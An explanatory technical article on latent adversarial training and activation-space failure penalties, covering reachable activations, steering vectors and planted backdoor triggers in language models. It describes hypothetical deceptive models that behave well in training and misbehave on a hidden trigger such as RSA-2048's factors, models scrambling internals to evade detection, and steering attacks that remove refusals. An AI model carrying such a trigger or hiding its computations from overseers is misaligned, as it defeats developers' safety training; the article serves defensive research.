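# Unreachable activations and over-conservatism in activation-space failure penalties

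## How a failure penalty on activations works

An activation-space failure penalty is a way to train a neural network against failures that its developers cannot find by testing. During training, an algorithm alters the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and the loss penalizes any bad output that results. The main form is latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration within a size limit. Researchers tried LAT first on image classifiers and later on large language models. Its most ambitious use in language models is against hidden triggers, which are rare input features, unknown to the developers, that switch a model to harmful behaviour.

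Many altered activations are ones that no text could produce. Requiring a model to behave well at those activations too may make it less useful on ordinary text. This loss is called over-conservatism.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the current vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

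An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer, so a prompt of twenty tokens has twenty activations at layer 8. Splitting the model at some layer gives a lower part f, which maps text to activations, and an upper part g, which maps those activations to an output. For an input x, the whole model computes g(f(x)). The split is useful because g receives only activations, not text, so we can change its input directly without writing a sentence that would produce the change.

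### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(g(f(x)), y), where y is the good answer to x. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Adversarial training makes this harder by altering the input so as to raise the loss, then training on the altered input. LAT moves the alteration to the other side of f. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective in essentially this form:

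min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

For each training example, the inner part searches for the perturbation δ that makes the good answer least likely. The size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius, in some chosen norm (a measure of a vector's length). The outer part then changes the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite this perturbation.

Trying every δ is out of the question, so the search runs by projected gradient descent. It begins with a zero or small random δ and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which tells for each number in the perturbation how much the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. The algorithm takes a step of size η in that direction:

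δ ← δ + η∇L

If the new δ is longer than ε, the algorithm projects it back to the limit by replacing it with εδ/‖δ‖. (The projection takes this form when the norm is Euclidean.) The algorithm repeats the gradient step and the projection a set number of times while the model's weights stay fixed. It then holds δ fixed and moves the weights one step to lower the loss. The next batch of examples gets new perturbations. Gradient search can stop at a local peak, so the perturbation it finds may not be the worst one within the limit.

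Text can't be attacked this directly, because tokens are discrete and a word can't be moved slightly in the direction of higher loss. Methods that attack the text itself have to try out substitutions, which takes more computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B by counting passes through the network. Training against adversarial text suffixes took about 6,600 times the computation of plain training to refuse harmful requests, while a method that combined latent adversarial training with perturbations of the token vectors took nine times.

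### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

The objective above is untargeted: the adversary pushes the model away from the good answer and has no preference about where it ends up. Gibberish raises the loss as well as sabotage does. In the targeted variant, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced as a general tool for language models, the adversary has a particular bad answer ỹ in view and picks δ to make that answer likely:

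min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

Training still updates the weights to make the good answer y more likely, but under a perturbation built to produce ỹ. For their work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), Sheshadri and colleagues assembled harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant harmful reply. Language models wrote all of this text, and the refusals came from Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models they then trained. The researchers perturbed the residual stream only at the request's tokens. The adversary and the model are optimized toward different replies, so they share only the request.

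Developers need some knowledge of what a failure will look like to use targeted LAT, but they don't need to know what triggers it. This knowledge seems to help. In the same jailbreak experiments, targeted LAT did about as well as untargeted LAT against some attacks and much better against others. For a failure that nobody has imagined, developers can use only untargeted LAT.

### A trigger that no one can write

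Perturbing activations saves computation, but the original reason for doing it was that some failures have triggers that no search over inputs will ever find. The standard example comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives it in full. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two primes, that a company published as a factoring challenge. A model could pass its training and then behave differently once deployed by behaving well on every input except one that contains the two factors of RSA-2048. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find them, which nobody is known to have done. Adversarial training on inputs would therefore never catch this model, even though someone may well publish the factors eventually.

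There is more reason to doubt that RSA-2048 will stay unfactored than there was in 2019. In September 2026, Weis used the AI model Claude to factor a smaller number from the same challenge (*RSA-896*, 2026). In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms (Anthropic, 2026). *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported no public evidence for a November claim that RSA-2048 itself had been cracked.

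The argument would still hold if someone factored RSA-2048 because, as Hubinger points out, any condition that is easier to check than to bring about would work. The condition could be a date, if the model can tell from its input that training must be over. A harder case is a condition that may be impossible to satisfy, such as the appearance of a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. RSA-2048 has factors, so an input containing them exists, but nobody knows whether any input contains a counterexample to the conjecture.

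The lower layers of the RSA-2048 model multiply the candidate factors and compare the product with the stored number. They then pass the result, a single yes or no, to the layers that choose the output. One direction in the residual stream might encode this result, with the activations' component along it close to zero on all ordinary text and large when the check succeeds. An adversary that can edit activations doesn't need the factors. It can add that direction to the activations of a harmless prompt, and the upper layers will respond as if the prompt had contained the factors. The model then misbehaves during training, where the loss can penalize it.

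This is a sketch of how such a model might work, and a real one may be less tidy. It illustrates the method's main assumption, which is that changing the model's activations directly can cause the failure even when nobody can construct the input that triggers it.

### Two conditions that pull apart

Christiano's more general idea was to let the adversary offer a pseudo-input instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input is a description of a situation in which the model would fail. For example, the adversary can describe "an input that contains a factorization of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. A perturbed activation plays the same role in numerical form. It stands in for whatever input would have produced it, if one exists.

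Hubinger reports two conditions that Christiano set for any scheme of this kind. It must remain easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input easily.

"Unacceptably" has a narrow meaning here that excludes honest mistakes and uninteresting behavior. A model is meant to be able to meet this standard always, without its task becoming much harder. Untargeted LAT is stricter because its loss rises whenever the good answer becomes less likely, whether the model has become malicious or only confused. Some of the strain that LAT puts on a model may come from this stricter standard, and that part would remain even if every perturbed activation matched a real input.

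Even with the narrow standard, the two conditions conflict. If the adversary may use only activations that some real input produces, the model only has to behave well on real inputs, as intended. But the surest way for the adversary to show that an activation qualifies is to exhibit the input, which for the RSA-2048 model means factoring the number. If the adversary may use any vector, it will find a failure immediately, even in a perfectly safe model. A model could pass this test only by ignoring its activations, for instance by refusing every request. Refusal counts as acceptable, so this model would incur no penalty but would be useless.

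Christiano dealt with this by restricting what counts as a pseudo-input. He allowed "an input that contains X" but not a description that picks out inputs by their result, such as whatever inputs would turn the model murderous, because that description already includes the failure and no model could pass. Hubinger doubted that this distinction would be natural to draw and preferred to weight pseudo-inputs by how probable they are in deployment. The distinction is even harder to draw for activations, because you can't tell just by looking at a vector of 4,096 numbers whether it describes a rare situation or already includes the failure.

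### The Surgeon

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned the idea into a concrete proposal for neural networks. A Surgeon edits the activations of an Agent, the model in training. After the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon is given what the Agent was about to do and looks for edits, such as adding 5 to a neuron's activation, that lead to a high loss. Training then updates the Agent with the edits held constant. Jermyn compares the edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can put the idea of hurting people into the Agent's processing of a harmless prompt, and the Agent has to learn not to act on it.

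Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, much simpler than the Agent, so people could be sure what it was doing. A large neural network in that role might have aims of its own and train the Agent to share them.

The main worry in the proposal is that the Surgeon's job is too easy. If a model should never output the word "kill", a Surgeon with free access to the final layer can push the activations toward that word and make any model output it. We learn nothing about hidden triggers from this, and no training could prevent it. Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, cap the size of each edit, and let it change perhaps a tenth of a layer's activations, since otherwise it could replace the Agent's whole internal state. This failure is easy to notice because the Agent keeps losing however long it trains. One could start with a heavily restricted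 Surgeon and loosen the restrictions as the Agent improves, though Jermyn expected that a sufficiently free Surgeon would beat even a very safe Agent.

The restrictions can also keep the Surgeon from triggering the failure it is looking for. One commenter on the proposal supposed that the RSA-2048 model's switch is a single number that becomes very large when the factors appear. With a small cap on each edit, the Surgeon can't move that number far enough. It would have to make many small edits further down instead, and finding the right ones could be as hard as factoring. Jermyn raised a related problem, that a deceptive model might scramble its internal computations so thoroughly that no edit has a predictable effect. Other commenters asked whether the training might itself encourage this by removing only the switches a Surgeon can find, and Jermyn conceded that it could. The post proposes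 applying LAT from the start of training, before a model has learned to deceive, but offers no remedy for a model that already deceives robustly.

### What the perturbation is for

The penalty is meant to protect against inputs that developers did not foresee, such as jailbreaks, new kinds of attack, and triggers that someone planted in the training data. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that it is not meant to defend against someone who breaks into a running model and edits its activations. The perturbation is applied only during training; once the model is in use, δ is zero and the model computes g(f(x)). Good behaviour at a perturbed activation therefore matters only if training for it also changes what the model does at activations that real inputs produce.

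A model's internal representations are more compressed and abstract than its inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore expect that a failure that is nearly impossible to find among all possible texts may be fairly easy to find among the concepts the model uses to process them. They also knew that the search would reach internal states that no real input can produce. They explain in a footnote that the mappings from layer to layer are typically not surjective, meaning that they do not reach every point of the space they map into.

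They count this as an advantage. An adversary limited to states that developers know how to produce would find only the failures that developers could already find, and the extra freedom gives LAT a chance to find the rest. This is clearly true for the RSA-2048 model. But the same freedom also allows the Surgeon that forces a harmless model to output the word "kill", and the loss function penalizes both failures in the same way.

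## Which activations an input can produce

Asking whether any text could have produced the edited activations is one way to distinguish a real hidden trigger from a failure that the Surgeon has forced on a harmless model. Researchers often call an activation "off-manifold" when they think no text could produce it, but the term conflates three questions that can have different answers.

### Three questions in one term

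An activation is exactly reachable if some input to the unmodified model produces that same vector. It is close to reachable if some input produces a vector whose distance from it is below some threshold. Ideally, the distance measure and threshold are chosen so that the upper layers would process the two vectors alike. An activation is typical if it resembles the activations that a sample of ordinary text produces. Unlike exact reachability, typicality depends on the sample as well as the model.

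A triggered activation is reachable but not typical. In the RSA-2048 example, some input contains the factors, so its activation is reachable by definition. But no ordinary text contains them, so that activation lies far from everything in the sample, however large. A developer who discarded every atypical perturbation would therefore discard the one LAT is meant to find.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If we add a billionth to one of the 4,096 numbers in an ordinary sentence's activation, the result is typical and extremely close to a reachable activation, but almost certainly no text produces it exactly.

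How typical an activation is does affect the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving an activation in a straight line between two concepts took it off the activation manifold and produced unnatural outputs, while moving it along the manifold kept the outputs natural. But a strange enough input may still produce an unnatural activation.

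### Why text leaves gaps

Casper and colleagues put unreachable activations down to the layers, which typically can't output every vector. That is true of some networks. In most current language models, though, the layers are not the obstacle, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved. These models rescale a layer's input x to a bounded size before computing the update, then add the update to the original x:

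g(x) = h(N(x)) + x

Here N is the rescaling and h is the rest of the layer's computation. Because N(x) is bounded, the update h(N(x)) has length at most some number M. To make the layer output a target y, we need an x that satisfies x = y − h(N(x)). The right-hand side always lies within a distance M + ‖y‖ of the origin, so as a function of x, it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the x we need. The same argument works for whole sequences of vectors and for stacks of layers.

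If users could feed in any vectors, every activation would be reachable. But users can only feed in tokens, and each token has one fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorem therefore doesn't apply to prompts. Some activations are unreachable because there is only a finite number of possible text inputs.

Each prompt up to the maximum length gives one activation at its last position in a given layer, so there are at most as many of these activations as there are prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that there are exactly as many, because two different prompts almost never share an activation. Their proof is worth following because the main result on steering reuses it. Let r(s; θ) be the last-position activation for prompt s in a model with weights θ, and for two different prompts s and s′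 define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. For standard transformer components, h is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Random initial weights have probability zero of landing in a set of measure zero, and they also prove that a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't move the weights into it.

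The researchers also looked for collisions directly by comparing the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. They found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through the model. They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SipIt tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next. It recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error in about 28 seconds on average.

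These theorems treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in a large sample of prompts after rounding activations to 8 bits per number, and a few after rounding to 4 bits. Even at ordinary 16-bit precision, some long prompts must share an activation at a single position, because there are more possible prompts than activations. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values, or about 10^19,728, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens.

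### No prompt for a steered activation

A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no prompt can put a model into the state that steering produces. In their setup, steering adds the same vector v at every token position, so each steered activation also depends on the steered activations before it.

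The proof replaces one of the two prompts in the collision argument with a steered prompt:

g(θ) = ‖r′ − (r̃ + v)‖²

Here r′ is the activation of a candidate prompt, and r̃ is what the model computes for the steered prompt just before adding v. If g is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, a given candidate matches with probability zero. There are finitely many candidates, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

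For a random v this follows almost immediately, but in practice steering vectors aren't random. They are usually computed by averaging a model's activations over prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Such a vector depends on the same weights as the reachable activations, so steering with it might systematically produce activations that are also reachable. Mishra and colleagues show that the argument still applies, because an average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic and they construct weights for which g isn't zero. Their construction assumes that the prompts in the two groups vary in length and don't all have the same token at any position, which is true of any realistic set.

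The paper also considers an adversary who picks v to be exactly the difference between the activations of two prompts. This forces a match at one position, but the same vector almost surely fails to produce a match at the next. The result depends on using one vector throughout. LAT's adversary can choose a different perturbation at each position, so it could in principle reproduce another prompt's activations at every position, if the perturbation radius allowed it. The theorem therefore establishes that steering with a single vector produces unreachable activations, but not that every perturbation LAT might use does.

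The experiments used three small chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers steered each model away from refusing ten harmful requests, and towards an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. SipIt recovered every original prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This failure is weaker evidence than it seems that no prompt can produce the steered activations. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt had roughly as many candidates as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and a match would have been surprising. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original.

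When the search chose the token nearest to the steered activation at each position, instead of requiring an exact match, the nearest prompt it found was usually the original. The model answered that prompt as it would without steering.

To allow longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing. Its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, whereas they should have moved closer if such prompts worked in the same way as steering. In the other two models, the distance grew more slowly, but the activations never came close to matching the steered ones.

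Some of this movement may have nothing to do with refusal, since any long text before a request changes its activations, and the experiment has no comparison with equally long harmless text. In another test, which partly avoids this problem, the researchers showed the Llama model the text it had produced under steering and asked it to copy it. The model copied the text word for word, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones, so the same output can come from quite different internal states.

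Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that failed searches can't prove that no prompt exists, so they rely on the theorem for that. The theorem covers exact real numbers but not rounding, though the Llama model with 4-bit weights behaved the same way in their tests.

### A model that resists text but not steering

Mishra and colleagues tried two attacks on Llama-3-8B, both with and without the latent adversarial training (LAT) of Sheshadri and colleagues, using 572 harmful requests. One was a simple text-only attack, and the other was steering against refusal.

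| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| The same model after LAT | 0% | 0% | 91% |

LAT stopped the text attack completely but barely affected steering. A developer who tested only steering would conclude that the training had failed. The result also suggests that a model can resist text attacks without behaving well at every activation, which is encouraging for anyone worried about over-conservatism. But this was only one simple attack, and better ones may succeed.

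The scores are also rough, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so even gibberish could count as a success. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found that, on other models, a test of this kind gave success rates about twice as high as a classifier that checks whether the reply is harmful. The true success rate for steering may be well below 91%, though it is probably still far from zero.

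### Why exact unreachability is a poor test

A finite set of points has no volume, so a perturbation drawn at random from even a tiny ball almost surely lands on an activation that no text produces. An ordinary activation with a billionth added to one number is unreachable in the same sense as a heavily steered one, so the theorem alone does not show that activation-space penalties train models on impossible situations.

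Training on that tiny perturbation doesn't hurt performance. The upper layers are continuous, so their output hardly changes, and a model that gives the good answer at the original activation will also give it at the altered one. If exact unreachability made a penalty over-conservative, every such penalty would be equally over-conservative, whatever its radius. A penalty could hurt performance if it requires good behaviour at activations that differ from all reachable ones in ways that change the upper layers' output. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close the penalised activations are to reachable ones to future work.

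### Counting prompts

Counting gives part of the answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are 128,000^10, or about 10^51, ten-token prompts. Suppose the adversary may move an activation anywhere within a ball of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions. A perturbed activation counts as close to reachable if some prompt's activation lies within 0.1 of it.

A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 therefore has 0.1^4,096 times the volume of the unit ball, so it takes at least 10^4,096 such balls to cover the unit ball. There are only 10^51 ten-token prompts. Even if their activations were spread through the unit ball as efficiently as possible, nearly every point in it would be more than 0.1 away from all of them.

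Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 128,000, or about 10^5.1, so the number passes 10^4,096 at around 800 tokens. For a single position, counting therefore rules out closeness only if the prompts are shorter than about 800 tokens, and models now accept far longer ones.

LAT usually perturbs many positions at once, however. If it perturbs all n positions of a prompt, the perturbation has 4,096n dimensions, and covering the possibilities takes at least 10^(4,096n) balls. There are only about 10^(5.1n) prompts of the same length, so the share of joint perturbations that are close to some prompt shrinks as n grows. For ten tokens, that share is at most about one in 10^40,909. A longer prompt could match the perturbed activations at only its last n positions, but it would need about 800 tokens per matched position, or 8,000 tokens for ten positions.

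The first of the argument's three main weaknesses is that it can rule closeness out but cannot establish it. More than 10^4,096 prompts would be enough to cover the ball if their activations were spread evenly, but activations cluster, so large parts of the ball may be empty however long the prompts are.

The result also describes points chosen at random by volume, whereas LAT's adversary follows the gradient to particular directions, which may be the ones that real inputs use. A triggered activation takes up no volume, so a statement about nearly all perturbations doesn't establish whether the one that matters is reachable.

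Finally, the argument gives all 4,096 dimensions equal weight, but most of them may not affect the upper layers' output. If only 100 directions affected the output, covering the ball in those directions would take at least 10^100 smaller balls, and there are more 20-token prompts than that. The number of directions in which activations actually vary is their intrinsic dimension, which differs between layers. In the RSA-2048 model, a perturbation might need to match the triggered activation along only one direction to produce the same failure.

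### How close text gets in practice

Akar tested how close unsteered activations can come to steered ones by searching for text that imitates steering. The steering vector made a model answer English questions in German. For each question, an algorithm searched for 20 tokens to append so that the unsteered activations would match the steered ones. It compared activations at four layers, at the fixed markers that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. Twenty tokens allow more than 10^100 combinations, but that is far too few to come near an arbitrary target. During the search, the distance to the steered activations fell at first, then levelled off.

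Although the match was imperfect, the added text made four small models answer in German on 87% to 100% of 30 questions. Steering at the same markers worked on 90% of questions in the one model where Akar measured it, so the text did about as well as the vector it imitated. Text could therefore reproduce the effect of steered activations that were almost certainly unreachable.

This was an easy case, because anyone can make a model answer in German by asking. When Akar steered against refusal, text imitated the steering less reliably, and it could match the steered activations fairly well without reproducing the behaviour. Akar also tested matching more positions. He placed the added text before the question, so that it could affect the question's activations, and compared matching the markers alone with matching the question as well. Including the question reduced success from 60% to 33%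 and from 67% to 30% at the two higher steering strengths, but raised it slightly at the lowest, from 17% to 23%. The overall pattern fits the counting argument, though 30 questions on one model are limited evidence.

Akar also let the search use arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. These got closer to the target, as expected if the obstacle is that text is discrete. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token then eliminated the effect, and no question got a German answer. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) had already reported that the nearest tokens are a poor guide to what such vectors do.

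*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how an altered activation can have the same effect as text without being the same activation. It considers a single attention head, the part of a layer that collects information from earlier positions. Each earlier token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it contributes. Adding a token to the prompt changes the head's output. Zhu and Zhu prove that altering the vector of a token already in the prompt can produce exactly the same output, provided the vector can be moved in a direction that changes how well the token's key matches the current query without changing its value. The token's attention and value can then be set separately, so the altered token can contribute what the original and added tokens would have contributed together.

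The proof holds the rest of the context fixed and covers only one layer, so it doesn't establish that the whole model would behave identically. Matching also generally becomes less accurate as more tokens are added or altered. Still, the proof shows why raw distance between activations can mislead, since two vectors that are far apart may have the same effect on the inputs to later layers.

Outputs are much easier to reach than the activations that produce them. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts to put in front of passages from Wikipedia. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make the passage's true next token the model's top prediction at least 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could do the same for some tokens that the model had ranked among the least likely. So if an activation that leads to a bad output is unreachable,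 that is not evidence that the output is unreachable too.

The same researchers also proved a limit on what prompts can make a single attention layer output. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), an output is unreachable if a certain component of it exceeds a bound that grows in proportion to the number of tokens the prompter controls. Unlike the counting argument, this result can show that a particular output is unreachable. But it covers only one layer at a time, and it rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer.

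### The penalized region and the reachable set

The region that LAT penalizes is a collection of balls of radius ε, one around the activation of each training example. It overlaps with the set of reachable activations, but neither contains the other.

| Activation | Exactly reachable? | Typical? | Inside a ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary training prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a billionth added to one number | Almost surely not | Yes | Yes |
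| From a prompt with a hidden trigger | Yes | No | Only if the trigger moves it by no more than ε from some example |
| A random point in a large ball | Almost surely not | Usually not | Yes |

The overlap contains more than the training examples. The two closest prompt activations that Nikolaou and colleagues found halfway through Llama-3.1-8B were 0.129 apart, so a ball of radius 0.2 around either one would include the other. Activations of prompts that differ by a word or two may often fall within each other's balls.

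Some reachable activations lie outside every ball. A hidden trigger can move an activation further than ε, and an unusual prompt may resemble nothing in the training set. Even a model that behaved perfectly inside the balls could fail on these activations, so the penalty cannot rule out failure. In practice, gradient search may also miss failures inside the balls.

The penalty also isn't tight, because nearly all of each ball is unreachable. Some of its requirements on unreachable activations are harmless, like the one at the billionth-sized change. Others may prevent the model from using differences that matter for real inputs.

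The same mismatch arises when the adversary perturbs the token vectors before the first layer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) defines a text attack as appending any sequence of tokens up to some length, and a continuous attack as moving each existing token's vector within a small ball. A continuous attack can't add positions, and most points in the balls don't correspond to any token.

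Unreachable points are less of a problem for images than for activations. If an adversary changes the pixels of a picture slightly, the result is, apart from rounding, another picture that someone could give the classifier. Adversarial training on pixels therefore doesn't use inputs that can't exist, though it may still miss failures outside its perturbation balls.

Enlarging the balls covers more reachable activations, but it adds unreachable ones much faster. In 4,096 dimensions, doubling ε multiplies a ball's volume by 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233. The reachable set also changes during training. When LAT updates the layers below the perturbation, every prompt's activation shifts, so a triggered activation that started inside a ball may end up outside it.

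## When an unreachable activation reveals a real hidden trigger

Suppose LAT finds a perturbed activation at which a model writes malicious code, and no text produces that activation. Training against this failure can still protect the model from a real hidden trigger if three things are true:

1. The trigger works by putting the model into some internal state, which the later layers turn into bad behaviour.
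2. A perturbation can put the model into a state that the later layers treat in the same way.
3. Training the model to behave well in the perturbed state also weakens its response to the trigger.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. The model may recognize the trigger only after the layer that LAT perturbs. The perturbation may cause the bad output through a pathway that no input uses. Or training may block the perturbation's pathway to the bad output but not the trigger's.

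Most of the evidence comes from triggers that researchers planted, usually by adding examples of the bad behaviour to the training data. A planted trigger and the behaviour it sets off are together called a backdoor, or trojan. The researchers know the trigger, so they can check whether a defence that doesn't use this knowledge has worked.

### What a trigger does inside the model

A trigger can affect the output only through the activations, so it must change them somewhere. LAT works only if that change is already present at the perturbed layer and is simple enough for a gradient search to imitate.

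In small models, the change does look simple. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of several backdoored 7-billion-parameter models at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger. The triggers ranged from the word "SUDO" to a statement of the current year, but within each model the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The plots reduce 4,096 dimensions to two, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

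Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested the idea by editing the weights of two 4-billion-parameter models. They took the difference between the average activations with and without the trigger, then stopped the middle and later layers from writing to the residual stream along that direction. The edit protected the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, which overlapped with the trigger direction. Averaged over six backdoors, the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's response fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in one model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in the other. So most of the trigger's effect depended on a single direction at each layer, though they needed the trigger to find it.

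The change also has to appear early enough. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced a trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers gave it a harmless backdoor that switches it from English to French after three particular Latin words. The researchers disabled the trigger by replacing its token vectors with noise or with ordinary words. They then copied in the last position's activation from a normal triggered run, at one layer, and measured how much of the shift towards French came back. At layer 3, the copied activation restored between 1% and 47% of the shift, depending on how they had disabled the trigger. The share rose steeply over the next few layers, as attention heads gathered information about the three words into the last position.

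Below those layers, the last position doesn't yet hold a combined "trigger present" signal for a perturbation to imitate. The adversary would have to reproduce something like the three words themselves, and developers use LAT to avoid searching for the trigger words. This affects only a few layers in this family of models, since *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that even the 24-billion-parameter version forms its trigger signal within the first four to seven layers.

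But these triggers are fixed strings, which are easy to recognize. The RSA-2048 model may not finish its multiplication until a much later layer, and an adversary that perturbs an earlier layer still has to supply the factors. Late detection is therefore the biggest problem for triggers that take a lot of computation to check, including some that no search over text would find.

Kulumba and colleagues also found that replacing the last position's activation at any single layer removed about 95% or more of the shift to French, so nearly all of the effect passed through one position. This helps LAT because a perturbation could imitate this trigger without matching the triggered activations at every position at once, which is very unlikely by the counting argument.

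### Differences that later layers ignore

Even at one position, a perturbed activation is unlikely to match the triggered one exactly. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of mismatch in interpretability research, where people alter activations to learn how a model works. If the model never produces the altered activation on its own, the experiment may reveal little about its normal behavior. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution, and then asked when this matters.

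They call one kind of mismatch harmless because the later layers ignore it. They define the behavioural null-space of a function ψ, with respect to a set of activations X, as

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

Here ψ can be everything after the altered layer, written g in the notation for LAT. The behavioural null-space contains every vector that one can add to any activation in X without changing the output. The simplest case is a weight matrix W and a vector v with Wv = 0, since then W(x + v) = Wx.

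This definition makes the second step of the argument precise. Let h* be the activation that the trigger produces, and let h + δ be the perturbed activation. If the two differ by a vector v in N(g, {h*}), then

g(h + δ) = g(h* + v) = g(h*)

and the perturbation causes exactly the failure that the trigger would. In practice an approximate match will do.

The definition also makes a match hard to check, because developers don't have h*. They can test a direction at ordinary activations, but it may affect the later layers at h* and not at ordinary activations, or the reverse.

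### A pathway that no ordinary input uses

Grant and colleagues call a mismatch pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. This is a part of the network that stays inactive on all natural activations but affects the output once someone alters them. They give a small example in which an activation has four numbers (a, b, c, d) and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

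u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network puts an input in class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise in class B.

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
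| Altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding a steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the two class-B activations makes both count as class A. The vector is the average class-A activation minus the average class-B one. One of the altered activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), counts as class A only because it turns on u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. The change of class is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the steering vector captures how the network distinguishes the classes.

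In interpretability this is a nuisance, because a researcher could mistake u₃ for part of the network's normal method. For a failure penalty, it could be what developers are looking for. Let class A be a harmful output, and suppose the lower layers produce (0, 0, 1, −1.5) whenever a rare password appears in the text. Then u₃ is 0.5, the other units are zero, and the output is harmful. The unit u₃ detects the trigger, and the altered activation exposes it even though no text produces that activation. All three units give the same values for the altered and triggered activations, so the difference between the two activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1), is in the behavioural null-space at the triggered activation.

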